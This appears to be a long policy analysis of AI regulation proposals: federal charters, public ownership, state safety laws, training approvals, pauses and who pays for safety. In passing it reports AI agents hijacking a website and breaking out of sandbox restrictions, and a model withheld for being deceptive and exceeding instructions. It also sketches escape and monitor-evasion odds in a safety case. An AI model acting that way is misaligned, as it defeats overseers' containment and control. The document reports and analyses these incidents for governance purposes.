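Later in 2025, Ball proposed a federal law that relied on existing liability rules and mandatory disclosure. The plan, described in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, would also have barred states from passing certain kinds of AI laws for three years. Congress has enacted neither of his proposals as of December 2026.

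The FRONTIER Act keeps the idea of competing private bodies but makes their reviews mandatory. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that Ball was affiliated with when he wrote his 2025 paper, praised the bill for letting the government revoke the license of a body that does poor work. But Fathom wanted the government to be able to make developers fix weaknesses early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent. The same criticism applies to Anthropic's draft.

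California's governor signed two bills on private oversight of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 resembled Ball's first plan. The state's attorney general would have chosen private organizations to certify AI models, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. AB 1405 began as a bill to make AI auditors enroll with a state agency and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. A federal law like Anthropic's draft could displace such rules, since it would override state requirements for outside audits.

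### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed an "accord on super intelligence". The companies included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* lists what the accord asks of them:

- strong internal controls to keep their products from hacking outside systems
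- an internal team to check that the products work as intended
- independent external auditors
- an independent committee of the board to oversee AI development.

The accord is voluntary and, according to the column, never mentions government oversight. Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who called for FDA-style approval in 2023, summarized the accord as the companies agreeing not to be regulated and asking the public to trust them.

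The accord could still do some good. Regular audits would give evaluators experience, which Anthropic's framework says the field lacks, and a board committee that receives a written warning will find it harder to claim ignorance later. But each company can choose its own auditors and decide what counts as a serious problem. If an auditor warned that a model was dangerous and the board decided to release it anyway, the accord would give the government no power to stop the release.

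## Public charters and public ownership of AI companies

Two days after the White House accord, Representative Jayapal released a plan to replace such voluntary promises with a federal permit. The charters in her National AI Charter Act would set terms for each AI company's ownership, board and products. Dayen (2026), in *Organized Money*, calls corporate charters an old but reliable method of regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, would go further and make the public an owner of the largest AI companies. As of December 2026, neither plan is law, and Jayapal's is a framework that has not been introduced as a bill.

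### What a charter would require

Congress would approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller companies, supervise all of them and manage federal testing. Charters would need reapproval every ten years.

| Kind of rule | What a chartered company would have to do |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Stay out of search, social media, retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. Avoid shared directors, cross-held stock and exclusive bundles. |
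| Safety | Show in an isolated government facility that a high-risk system is safe before releasing it. Accept later tests by officials and certified nonprofits. Maintain a shutdown mechanism that federal inspectors can trigger. |
| Governance | Give board seats to a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Appoint an independent chief safety officer. Certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. |
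| Labor and data | Recognize and bargain with unions. Pay for copyrighted works and get permission to use them. |

Jayapal combines ownership rules with safety rules because she thinks concentration and danger have the same causes. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she blames market structures, surveillance business models and profit motives for the risks of AI. The ownership rules come from utility law and resemble the separation that Narechania and Sitaraman propose. The safety rules are a form of hazard licensing, and would make sense even if many companies sold equally good models.

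This argument is more convincing for some harms than for others. A company that sells advertising has a reason to build a chatbot that lonely teenagers find hard to stop using. But a model's ability to help design a weapon comes from its training, and a developer with no search engine or cloud business could build the same model.

Broadband Breakfast's account of the framework mentions no regulated rates and no duty to serve every customer, both of which are usual for a utility. The nearest thing to price regulation is a ban on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to charge each customer a different price. Leaving out the duty to serve avoids a conflict with the power to shut a company down.

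Jayapal would also ban models with "rogue capabilities and catastrophic risks", including any that could escape human control, help build weapons of mass destruction or facilitate crime. Taken literally, the crime criterion would ban every capable chatbot, because anyone can use one to write a fraudulent email. A bill would have to specify which crimes count and how much a model must help with them to be banned.

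The Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal argues that the plan should be broad because when Congress treats privacy, child safety and workers' rights as separate issues, lobbyists can divide the people who have been harmed and stall each bill. The plan would leave existing state and federal laws in place and make breaking them a charter violation as well. Executives could face criminal charges for reckless or repeated offenses.

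A charter with so many conditions gives officials wide discretion. Almost any large company breaks some employment or copyright rule in ten years, and an administration that disliked the company could treat the breach as grounds for closing it. The law would need to reserve revocation for the most serious violations and set smaller penalties for the rest.

### How the bank model works

The Comptroller of the Currency, an official in the Treasury Department, charters national banks. Applicants must show that they have enough capital, competent managers and a plausible business plan. Examiners work inside the largest banks all year. The Comptroller can order a bank to change its practices, remove its executives or put it into receivership. Federal law also keeps banks out of most other businesses, partly to stop them from lending on easy terms to companies they own.

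Jayapal's framework has a counterpart for most of this, but not for the capital requirement, which is central to bank regulation. A bank that has lent $100 billion, $10 billion of it shareholders' money, can lose a tenth of its loans before depositors or their insurer lose anything. Examiners can calculate that margin and order the bank to increase it, but nobody can yet calculate a similar margin for an AI model.

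Charter fees would pay for the new authority, as fees from banks pay for the Comptroller's office. Fee funding protects a regulator from budget cuts by legislators, but can make it depend on the companies it supervises. The Office of Thrift Supervision got 12% to 15% of its revenue from Washington Mutual, a large savings bank it regulated. A Senate investigation found that the office had identified more than 500 serious problems at the bank over five years without forcing it to correct them. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history.

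An AI authority could be even more dependent on fees from the companies it charters. If five developers of equal size paid 80% of the fees, revoking one charter would cost the authority 16% of its budget. Congress could avoid this by making the remaining companies cover the shortfall automatically.

The bank model also shows how a charter requirement can limit entry without a formal cap on numbers. American regulators approved more than 100 new banks in most years before the 2008 financial crisis, and only a handful a year for most of the next decade. Approvals fell partly because supervision became stricter and partly because low interest rates had made new banks less profitable.

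### Approval by Congress

This part of Jayapal's plan departs from the model she cites, because Congress does not vote on individual national banks. It resembles the system of the early 19th century, when state legislatures usually created each bank by a special law. New York's ruling party gave charters to its friends. In 1838 New York began letting anyone who met published conditions open a bank, and Congress adopted the same principle for national banks during the Civil War.

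Congress itself chartered two national institutions. President Andrew Jackson made the second, the Bank of the United States, a campaign issue and vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832. Senator Daniel Webster, one of the bank's leading defenders, was also its paid lawyer.

An AI company would face the same kind of politics. Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can change anyone's legal rights only by passing a bill and sending it to the president. The House, the Senate or the president could therefore keep a new developer out of the market. Legislators can vote no without giving a reason, whereas an agency that refuses an application normally has to give reasons, and a court can overturn an arbitrary refusal.

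Established companies would have more money, more allies in Congress and much more at stake than a newcomer. Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) reported that Anthropic was recently worth $965 billion. If losing its charter would destroy that value, raising the chance of renewal by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth up to $965 million to its shareholders, a return few other lobbying campaigns offer.

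The workload could also be heavy. If 300 companies crossed the $1 billion threshold, each two-year Congress would have to consider about 60 renewals, plus any new applications. The Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024 enacted 274 laws in total. The framework would also need a rule for cases where Congress fails to vote on a renewal. Letting the charter lapse could cut off hundreds of millions of users because of a legislative delay, while letting it continue could allow Congress to avoid ever making a decision.

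A democratic argument for having Congress vote is that a handful of companies may come to affect everyone's work and safety, and elected representatives are more answerable to the public than agency officials. Congress would also decide in the open, while regulatory capture of an agency can be hard to see.

But requiring Congress to vote on each charter renewal would weaken the authority. Its inspectors might spend years documenting a developer's violations, and Congress could still renew the charter because the company employed people in enough districts. Congress could also refuse to renew the charter of a careful developer with powerful enemies. It could keep democratic control by setting the conditions itself and letting the authority apply them to each company, as bank regulators do with banks.

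Ten years is also a long time in AI. A charter granted in 2016 would have predated the transformer and come up for renewal in 2026. Oversight between renewals would have to rely mostly on testing and quarterly certification.

### Who would need a charter

The framework does not define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast points out, or explain how its ownership rules would apply to particular corporate structures. The term could cover only a few frontier developers or every business that trains or sells a model, including a two-person company that adapts an open-weight model to sort invoices.

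The ownership rules make the definition of an AI company more important. Many banks build their own software to detect fraud. If that made them AI companies, they would need charters they could not hold, because chartered companies may not own banks. A pharmaceutical company that trained a model to predict the shapes of proteins would have the same problem.

The rules would apply to the largest technology companies. Google would have to separate its models from its search and cloud businesses, and Amazon would have to separate its models from its cloud and retail businesses. The rules would also affect independent developers. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and the ban on cross-held stock might force them to sell their shares. A developer that owned its data centers would have to give up either the data centers or its models.

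The $1 billion threshold, like the financial ones in Anthropic's framework, is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up worth $900 million that needed to raise more money would have a reason to sell itself to a company that already had a charter, which would make the market more concentrated. Jayapal expects her charter to let more responsible competitors emerge. That is more likely if small companies whose models pose little danger need only register.

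### Sanders's bill

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public half the stock of the largest AI companies. His office announced it on June 18, 2026, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and it had not become law as of December 2026.

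According to the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company with at least $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centers, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics would pay a one-time tax of 50% of its equity, in stock rather than cash. The tax would be due 90 days after the bill became law, or within 90 days of the company reaching the threshold. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business. Unlike Jayapal, Sanders appears willing to let one company own both data centers and models.

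A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the stock. The president would nominate members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would have a chair, a vice chair, and one member each for labor, fund management, AI safety, privacy, and public safety. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the bill would create an entirely new regulatory regime as well as a tax.

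The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so the payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If everyone received $1,000, about $10 billion would be left for health care, education and housing.

The money would be hard to raise without giving up control, because frontier developers have no profits to distribute. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year to make its payments, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. To keep its votes, it would have to press the companies to become profitable and pay dividends.

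The threshold could discourage new competitors. The owners of a company worth $4 billion would lose $2 billion in stock when its annual sales rose from $199 million to $200 million. They might hold sales down, but a growing company could not do so for long. Investors would instead pay less for shares in start-ups, because they would expect to surrender half of them if the company succeeded.

### What votes and board seats can do

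Owning half of a company does not by itself give the public control over its models. Shareholders elect directors and vote on mergers, but they don't usually vote on whether to release a product. Sanders also wanted equal public representation on each company's board, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026). A proposal fails on a tied vote, so the public directors could block a release together, but only if the company's rules required board approval. To order a new safety test, they would need the vote of at least one private director.

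Even the fund's power to block decisions could be temporary. If a company sold new shares equal to 2% of its existing stock, the fund's stake would fall from 50% to about 49%, and the other shareholders together could outvote it. To prevent this, the law would have to give the fund either more shares each time the company issued stock or special voting rights.

Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat who ran for the Senate in 2026, proposed that publicly chosen directors hold a majority of the seats on AI companies' boards. His plan is not law as of December 2026. A majority could order safety tests as well as block releases, giving it more power than Sanders's directors and much more than Jayapal's three, who would be outvoted on a board of nine. If a president could appoint and dismiss El-Sayed's directors, the White House would control the company, while elected directors would have to campaign,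 probably against candidates the industry supported.

Legal control of a board also has practical limits. OpenAI's nonprofit board had no duty to make money for investors when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Public directors who halted a profitable model could face the same threat, especially if employees owned stock. A licensing requirement would weaken that threat, because the employees' new company would also need a license.

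### Whether a public owner would slow a company down

If the public profits from the growth of AI companies it owns, it has a reason to allow too much growth. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* supports Sanders's bill as a good start, but warns that it would tie taxpayers to the success of companies that displace workers and use vast amounts of electricity, leaving the public with a profitable but toxic asset.

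The annual payment would make this conflict visible to every voter. If a pause in training reduced the value of AI companies by 20%, the payment would fall from about $1,030 to about $820. Voters would see the smaller payment but not the lower risk of a catastrophe. Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would not lose money even if the AI bubble burst. The public would have paid nothing for its shares, but families and government programs would soon come to rely on the income.

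Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment roughly in half to help close a budget gap. Two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising larger payments. Sanders cites Alaska and Norway as models, but their funds hold a wide range of investments. A safety rule that hurt one industry would have little effect on their income, whereas Sanders's fund would own only AI companies.

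Research on other industries gives some reason for concern about public ownership. The political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro reported in 2016 that government-owned facilities in the United States broke clean air and drinking water laws more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalized. Officials may find it awkward to punish another part of government, and fines on a public body come out of taxpayers' money.

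Supporters answer that today's owners also want growth and have far less reason to care about the people it harms. Sanders says Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", and his commission would have a mandate to promote public safety. The public would also be harmed by a disaster, while private shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares.

Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and releasing a new model would add $20 billion to its value but carry a 1% chance of a disaster that would destroy the company and cost the public another $5 trillion. If the company were entirely privately owned, its owners' expected gain from the release would be $14.8 billion. If the public owned half through a fund, its share of that gain would be $7.4 billion, but it would also face an expected $50 billion of harm. A commission would block the release if it counted both, but approve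 it if it considered only the fund's value.

Sanders's commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and the summary does not rank them. The members for AI safety and public safety would need two more votes to win. A clear rule putting safety first would considerably strengthen the supporters' answer, but the commission would still need reliable evidence of the danger.

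Some proposals would give the public a financial interest in AI without votes in the companies. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. President Trump has mused about the government owning part of AI companies, which he called almost a partnership with the public. A fund that only collected income would give voters a reason to oppose restrictions but no way to influence the companies from inside.

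Under any form of public ownership, the body that holds the shares should not also be the safety regulator. Norway's government owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, and in 2004 it split offshore safety regulation from the agency that manages the country's petroleum. A safety authority that received none of the fund's income could block a model that the commission wanted to release. The fund could reduce its own conflict of interest by gradually exchanging its AI stock for a broad mix of investments, but it would give up its shareholder votes as it did so.

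## Which safety duties each regime could impose on a dominant developer

Most of the safety duties proposed for frontier developers do not depend on how many developers there are. A license can require tests, guards and inspectors whether there is one company or fifty. Utility regulation can also make customers pay for safety work, but this funding is reliable only if they cannot switch to a cheaper supplier. The table compares nine duties. A model's weights are its trained parameters.

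| Duty | Legal hook | What the regulator must be able to measure | Market it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Statute or release license | Dangerous abilities, how often safeguards fail, and whether the model acts differently during tests | Any |
| Approval before large training runs | Development license | Planned computation, how well the developer contains the model, and when it would stop the run | Any, though few applicants make reviews manageable |
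| Limits on internal use | Statute or license condition | Which model did which work, from logs that staff and models cannot alter | Any |
| Security of model weights | License condition, or a binding industry standard like NERC's for the power grid | Whether hired attackers can steal the weights | Any, but pointless for open-weight models |
| Resident inspectors | License condition | Whether inspectors see the same systems and records as employees | Any, but expensive with many developers |
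| Incident reports | Statute | Incidents that the developer did not report | Any |
| Required safety spending | Rate order or license condition | What the money bought as well as the amount | Concentrated, if regulated prices are to cover the cost; otherwise any |
| Ordered pauses | Emergency power in a statute or license | Evidence of danger, and whether the work has really stopped | Any, but hardest to use on a sole supplier |
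| Liability cover | License condition | The largest plausible loss, and whether the insurer could pay it | Any, though a shared fund works better with many members |

A charter like Jayapal's could contain any of these duties.

### What the law already requires

As of December 2026, no American law requires a frontier developer to have a license, but three states and the European Union require some of the safety duties in the table.

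California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days and send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

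New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 has the same reporting deadline, and both laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirements to undergo audits and publish a safety plan begin on January 1, 2028. The auditor checks compliance with the act, so a developer could pass by following a weak plan. Illinois also requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use, according to *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (Illinois Senate Republicans, 2026).

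Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers operate in all three states. None of the laws requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model.

The EU AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and it requires the developer to test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which comes close to the American proposals for stop orders. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Models on the market before the duties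 began have until August 2027 to comply.

The penalties also differ greatly. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. That is about $90 million a day. Illinois's maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, less than Anthropic's revenue for one hour. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue, which would be about $1 billion for Anthropic at its first-half rate.

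Reporting duties also work only if the regulator can learn what a company left out. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in the spring of 2026 and used it as a message board. Company officials knew weeks before the public did, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. A regulator could search a developer's logs for unreported incidents, protect employees who report them, and ask outside companies whether they have traced any attacks to the developer.

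Congress could override much of the state law. A House draft released in June would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would combine an override with federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft is law as of December 2026.

### Approval before training and limits on internal use

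Testing a model just before release is too late to prevent some dangers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation, and in September another agent got past the company's internet restrictions and consulted a public chatbot. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

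A safety case starts with a claim, for example that the model cannot reach the internet during training. The developer divides the claim into parts and gives evidence for each one. Suppose tests indicate that the model would escape its isolated computers once in 100 attempts, and that the monitoring system would miss one escape in 100. If the two failures are independent, an undetected escape happens once in 10,000 attempts. But a model capable enough to escape may also be good at fooling the monitor. If the monitor misses half of these escapes, the rate is one in 200. A regulator reviewing the case has to test assumptions such as independence, because if they are false, the developer can badly understate the risk even with correct arithmetic.

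Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, partly because the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

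A development license could require a safety review before a large training run and again at set points during it, since a model can acquire new abilities as it trains. OpenAI already requires an internal safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), but the company grants these approvals itself.

Internal use needs its own rules because a developer may benefit most from its best model before anyone else can use it. OpenAI's governance framework applies the risk assessments required by California and the EU to models it has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposes five principles for a federal law, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. None is law as of December 2026. Under the speed limit,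 according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its next frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.

This limit would delay development most when AI speeds up research the most. Suppose a developer would need 180 days to build its next model with its old tools, or 120 days with the new model's help. If it had to wait 90 days before using the new model, it would complete half the work with the old tools during the wait and the other half in the next 60 days. The project would take 150 days, 30 more than without the wait. If the new model could build its successor in 30 days, the project would take 105 days with the wait, a delay of 75 days.

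The regulator would have to know what the model was doing during the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the rule for itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company alone decides which work counts as safety research. Safety research is often hard to distinguish from product work, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. An inspector with access to the logs could catch obvious violations, but would need written rules for the borderline cases.

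Some critics want a stricter limit. Representative Greg Casar called on social media for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He and Sanders have a bill to impose one, but it was not law as of December 2026. Under a ban, someone would still have to decide which models people can control.

### Monitoring, security, inspectors and insurance

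OpenAI has set itself some standards that a regulator could measure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. An inspector could test this by planting a forbidden action without warning and timing the response. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers, so a developer spending $1 billion a year on that computation would pay about $200 million more, a cost that a competitor without the duty could avoid.

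Security is also fairly easy to test, because a regulator can hire people to try to steal the weights. Counting repairs is less useful. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI, but that figure does not show how many remain. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create an industry standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. That body could write detailed security rules, but they would bind a reluctant company only if a government agency enforced them.

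Amodei wants every frontier developer to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, much as examiners work inside large banks. A concentrated market needs fewer inspectors. If each developer needs 20, a regulator can cover five developers with 100 people, but would need 4,000 to cover 200 developers. The regulator should also rotate its inspectors, as the NRC does at nuclear plants.

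Nuclear power also offers a model for liability cover. Federal law requires the owner of a large reactor to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Five AI developers would have to contribute more than $3 billion each to create a fund of that size, and one disaster could cost far more than the fund held. Such cover would compensate some victims and give insurers a reason to inspect developers, but it cannot replace measures that prevent a catastrophe.

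Amodei says regulation should not exempt companies from civil liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill introduced in February 2026, would instead exempt a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This exemption could remove a developer's main financial reason to take precautions beyond those in its protocol.

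### Which developers the duties should cover

A law also needs a coverage trigger, a test for who must comply. The three state laws combine training compute with revenue. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) argues that the law should instead cover large developers as companies, based on a measure such as their spending on AI research.

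They object to compute triggers mainly because training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, but almost certainly used too little training compute to reach the usual 10^26 threshold. Reasoning models also improve when they have more time to think, and a training threshold does not count the compute used for this. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together, and the threshold might not cover any of them individually.

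Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 1.5 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data. The model exceeds the threshold only if the compute used to generate the data counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed runs, models that keep learning after release, and models whose designs came from other AI systems. Two states with the same threshold could classify the same model differently.

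A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but it could discourage developers from looking for them. A company might avoid regulation by not testing whether its model could help make a weapon, while a more careful competitor would be covered. Dangerous capabilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

Some risks come from a developer's conduct rather than from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its monitoring. It might combine a capable model that lacks knowledge of biological weapons with a weaker model that has it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers with banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug normally does not change in this way after it leaves the factory, so the government can more easily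 regulate each drug separately.

Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year or plans to in the current one. This has an advantage over the revenue test in the state laws because it would cover a laboratory that planned to spend that much but had not sold anything. Such a laboratory would escape the states' heavier duties even if it was training the most capable model in the world.

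A company that copies known methods could build a dangerous model for much less than $1 billion, so a spending trigger would miss it. The trigger would also miss someone who removed the safeguards from an open-weight model. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that company-level regulation should replace all other rules. A sensible law could limit inspectors and training approvals to large companies but require everyone to report serious incidents and keep models from helping people make weapons.

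Utility duties address market power, so they need a different trigger from safety licenses. A company could supply 80% of the market with a model that poses little danger. Its market share might justify price or access rules, but not inspecting every training run. A law that used market share to decide who needed a safety license would not cover a laboratory with no customers, even if it were the most dangerous developer in the country.

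### Who would pay for $2 billion of safety work

Suppose a dominant developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and $10 billion in running costs, and is considering spending $2 billion on extra safety work this year. The work would reduce the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. A disaster would cost the company $50 billion and everyone else $500 billion. The work is therefore worth $5.5 billion to society as a whole, but only $0.5 billion to the company.

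Under cost-of-service regulation, the company can ask the commission to let it raise prices by 10%. If the commission agrees and customers cannot leave, the customers pay the $2 billion and the company has a net gain of $0.5 billion. Because of the Averch–Johnson effect, the company may also propose new data centers where more staff would do more good. The commission would need safety experts to recognize such proposals.

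Under a price cap, revenue stays at $20 billion. The safety work would cost the company $2 billion and avoid an expected loss of $0.5 billion, leaving it $1.5 billion worse off. The regulator could raise the cap to cover the cost and take back any money the company did not spend, as California did with PG&E's pipeline budget. It would still have to check whether the work was done well.

Now suppose prices are unregulated and a rival skips the safety work. If the developer raises its prices by 10% and 30% of its customers switch, its revenue falls to $15.4 billion and its running costs to $7 billion. After paying for the safety work, it has $6.4 billion left. If it keeps its prices unchanged and absorbs the cost, it has $8 billion. If it skips the work like its rival, it has $10 billion. The $0.5 billion it would save by avoiding disasters is too small to change the decision.

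A license that required both companies to do the work would solve this problem without a monopoly. Each could raise its prices, and customers would have no cheaper supplier to switch to. Together they would spend $4 billion, while a monopolist would spend $2 billion, although they could share some of the research.

Liability could also change the decision, but a company can't pay more than it is worth. If our developer is worth $200 billion and is liable for all the harm it causes, a disaster could cost it at most $200 billion. Cutting the risk of disaster by one percentage point is then worth $2 billion to it, just enough to pay for the work. A company worth less would still have a financial reason to skip the work.

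Competition rewards safety that customers notice. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. According to Mowshowitz, Altman described this as a normal business decision, since the model would not have been good for users. Customers are much less likely to notice whether a developer protects its model weights or monitors its internal agents.

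A regulator could also require a minimum amount of safety work. Anthropic said that in a sample week in July, 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose its spending on safety research. If a law required 10%, a developer could comply partly by relabeling existing product work as safety work. The regulator would therefore have to define safety work and examine a sample of the projects.

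### Who would pay for idle computers during a pause

An ordered pause would be expensive because developers have promised to pay for computers whether or not they use them. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, according to a confidential draft of its prospectus that Reuters saw in September (CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*). About 80% of that was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

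The largest fixed commitments were $161.2 billion of equipment leases related to the chip company Broadcom, $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft. Another $84.5 billion, for computing capacity from xAI, was largely cancelable, but only with 90 days' notice, so canceling at the start of a pause would not reduce payments during the first three months.

If Anthropic paid Google, Amazon and Microsoft in equal monthly amounts over the terms of their contracts, it would owe them about $2.6 billion a month. The Broadcom leases would add about $1.3 billion a month if they lasted ten years. Payments during a three-month pause would then total about $12 billion. The actual total would be lower at first because Anthropic is still adding capacity. Its computing and infrastructure expenses averaged about $1.5 billion a month in the first half of 2026. IBTimes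 UK notes that the public version of the prospectus, filed in October, redacts the total commitment.

A training pause would idle only part of this capacity. If 40% of the computers train new models, and half of those can be switched to serving customers or safety research during the pause, 20% of the capacity would be idle, at a cost of about $2.4 billion over three months. An order to withdraw Anthropic's products would cost much more, because the company would also lose its revenue, which averaged $2.7 billion a month in the first half of the year.

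Without a special rule, shareholders would pay for computers left idle by a safety pause. That gives the company a reason to prevent accidents, but also to hide evidence that might lead to a pause. Under utility regulation, a prudence rule could let the company recover the cost from customers through higher prices, while a strict "used and useful" rule would leave it with shareholders. A developer with competitors would lose customers if it tried to charge them for idle computers.

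An opinion article in Common Dreams proposes a federal license that would let the government pause training or deployment regardless of any "take-or-pay" contract, which requires a buyer to pay for a minimum amount even if it uses less. The proposal is not law as of December 2026. A private contract cannot stop the government from halting a training run, but it does determine who pays for the idle computers. If the law excused Anthropic from paying, Google and Amazon would bear the loss and would charge more for future contracts to cover that risk.

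They might also use the computers themselves. Both develop models that compete with Anthropic's, so a pause that applied only to Anthropic could give its rivals more training capacity. An order covering every developer whose models had the same dangerous capability would avoid this, as would a rule against using the released computers for frontier training.

It would be better for taxpayers to compensate a developer for a pause order only when a court finds that the order had no reasonable basis. If the government had to pay for every pause that turned out to be unnecessary, officials might wait too long to act. The narrower rule would still protect companies against a hostile administration.

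A license could also require a developer to keep enough cash to survive a pause, much as a bank must have enough capital to absorb losses. At the averages above, a three-month reserve for Anthropic would be about $12 billion. The company had $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, according to The Indian Express. A reserve would tie up money that could pay for research, but the company would find it harder to argue that a short pause would ruin it.

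Voluntary pauses suggest that developers can afford short delays. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (The National, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose by more than 8% on the day it announced the delay, but this is weak evidence of what investors thought, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic also chose when to pause and kept selling its existing models, whereas a regulator might order a pause at a much worse time.

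### Limits of regulating one large developer

A commission that controls prices can make money available for safety, but it cannot tell from a company's accounts whether the company's monitoring would catch an escaping model. Hausman's study of nuclear power suggests that strict safety regulation can work without price regulation.

It is easier to inspect one company than many, but harder to replace it. If five developers each supply a fifth of the market and a regulator stops one, the other four can replace it by increasing their output by a quarter. If one developer supplies 80% and has to stop, the others must increase their output fivefold, and they are unlikely to have enough computers to do that.

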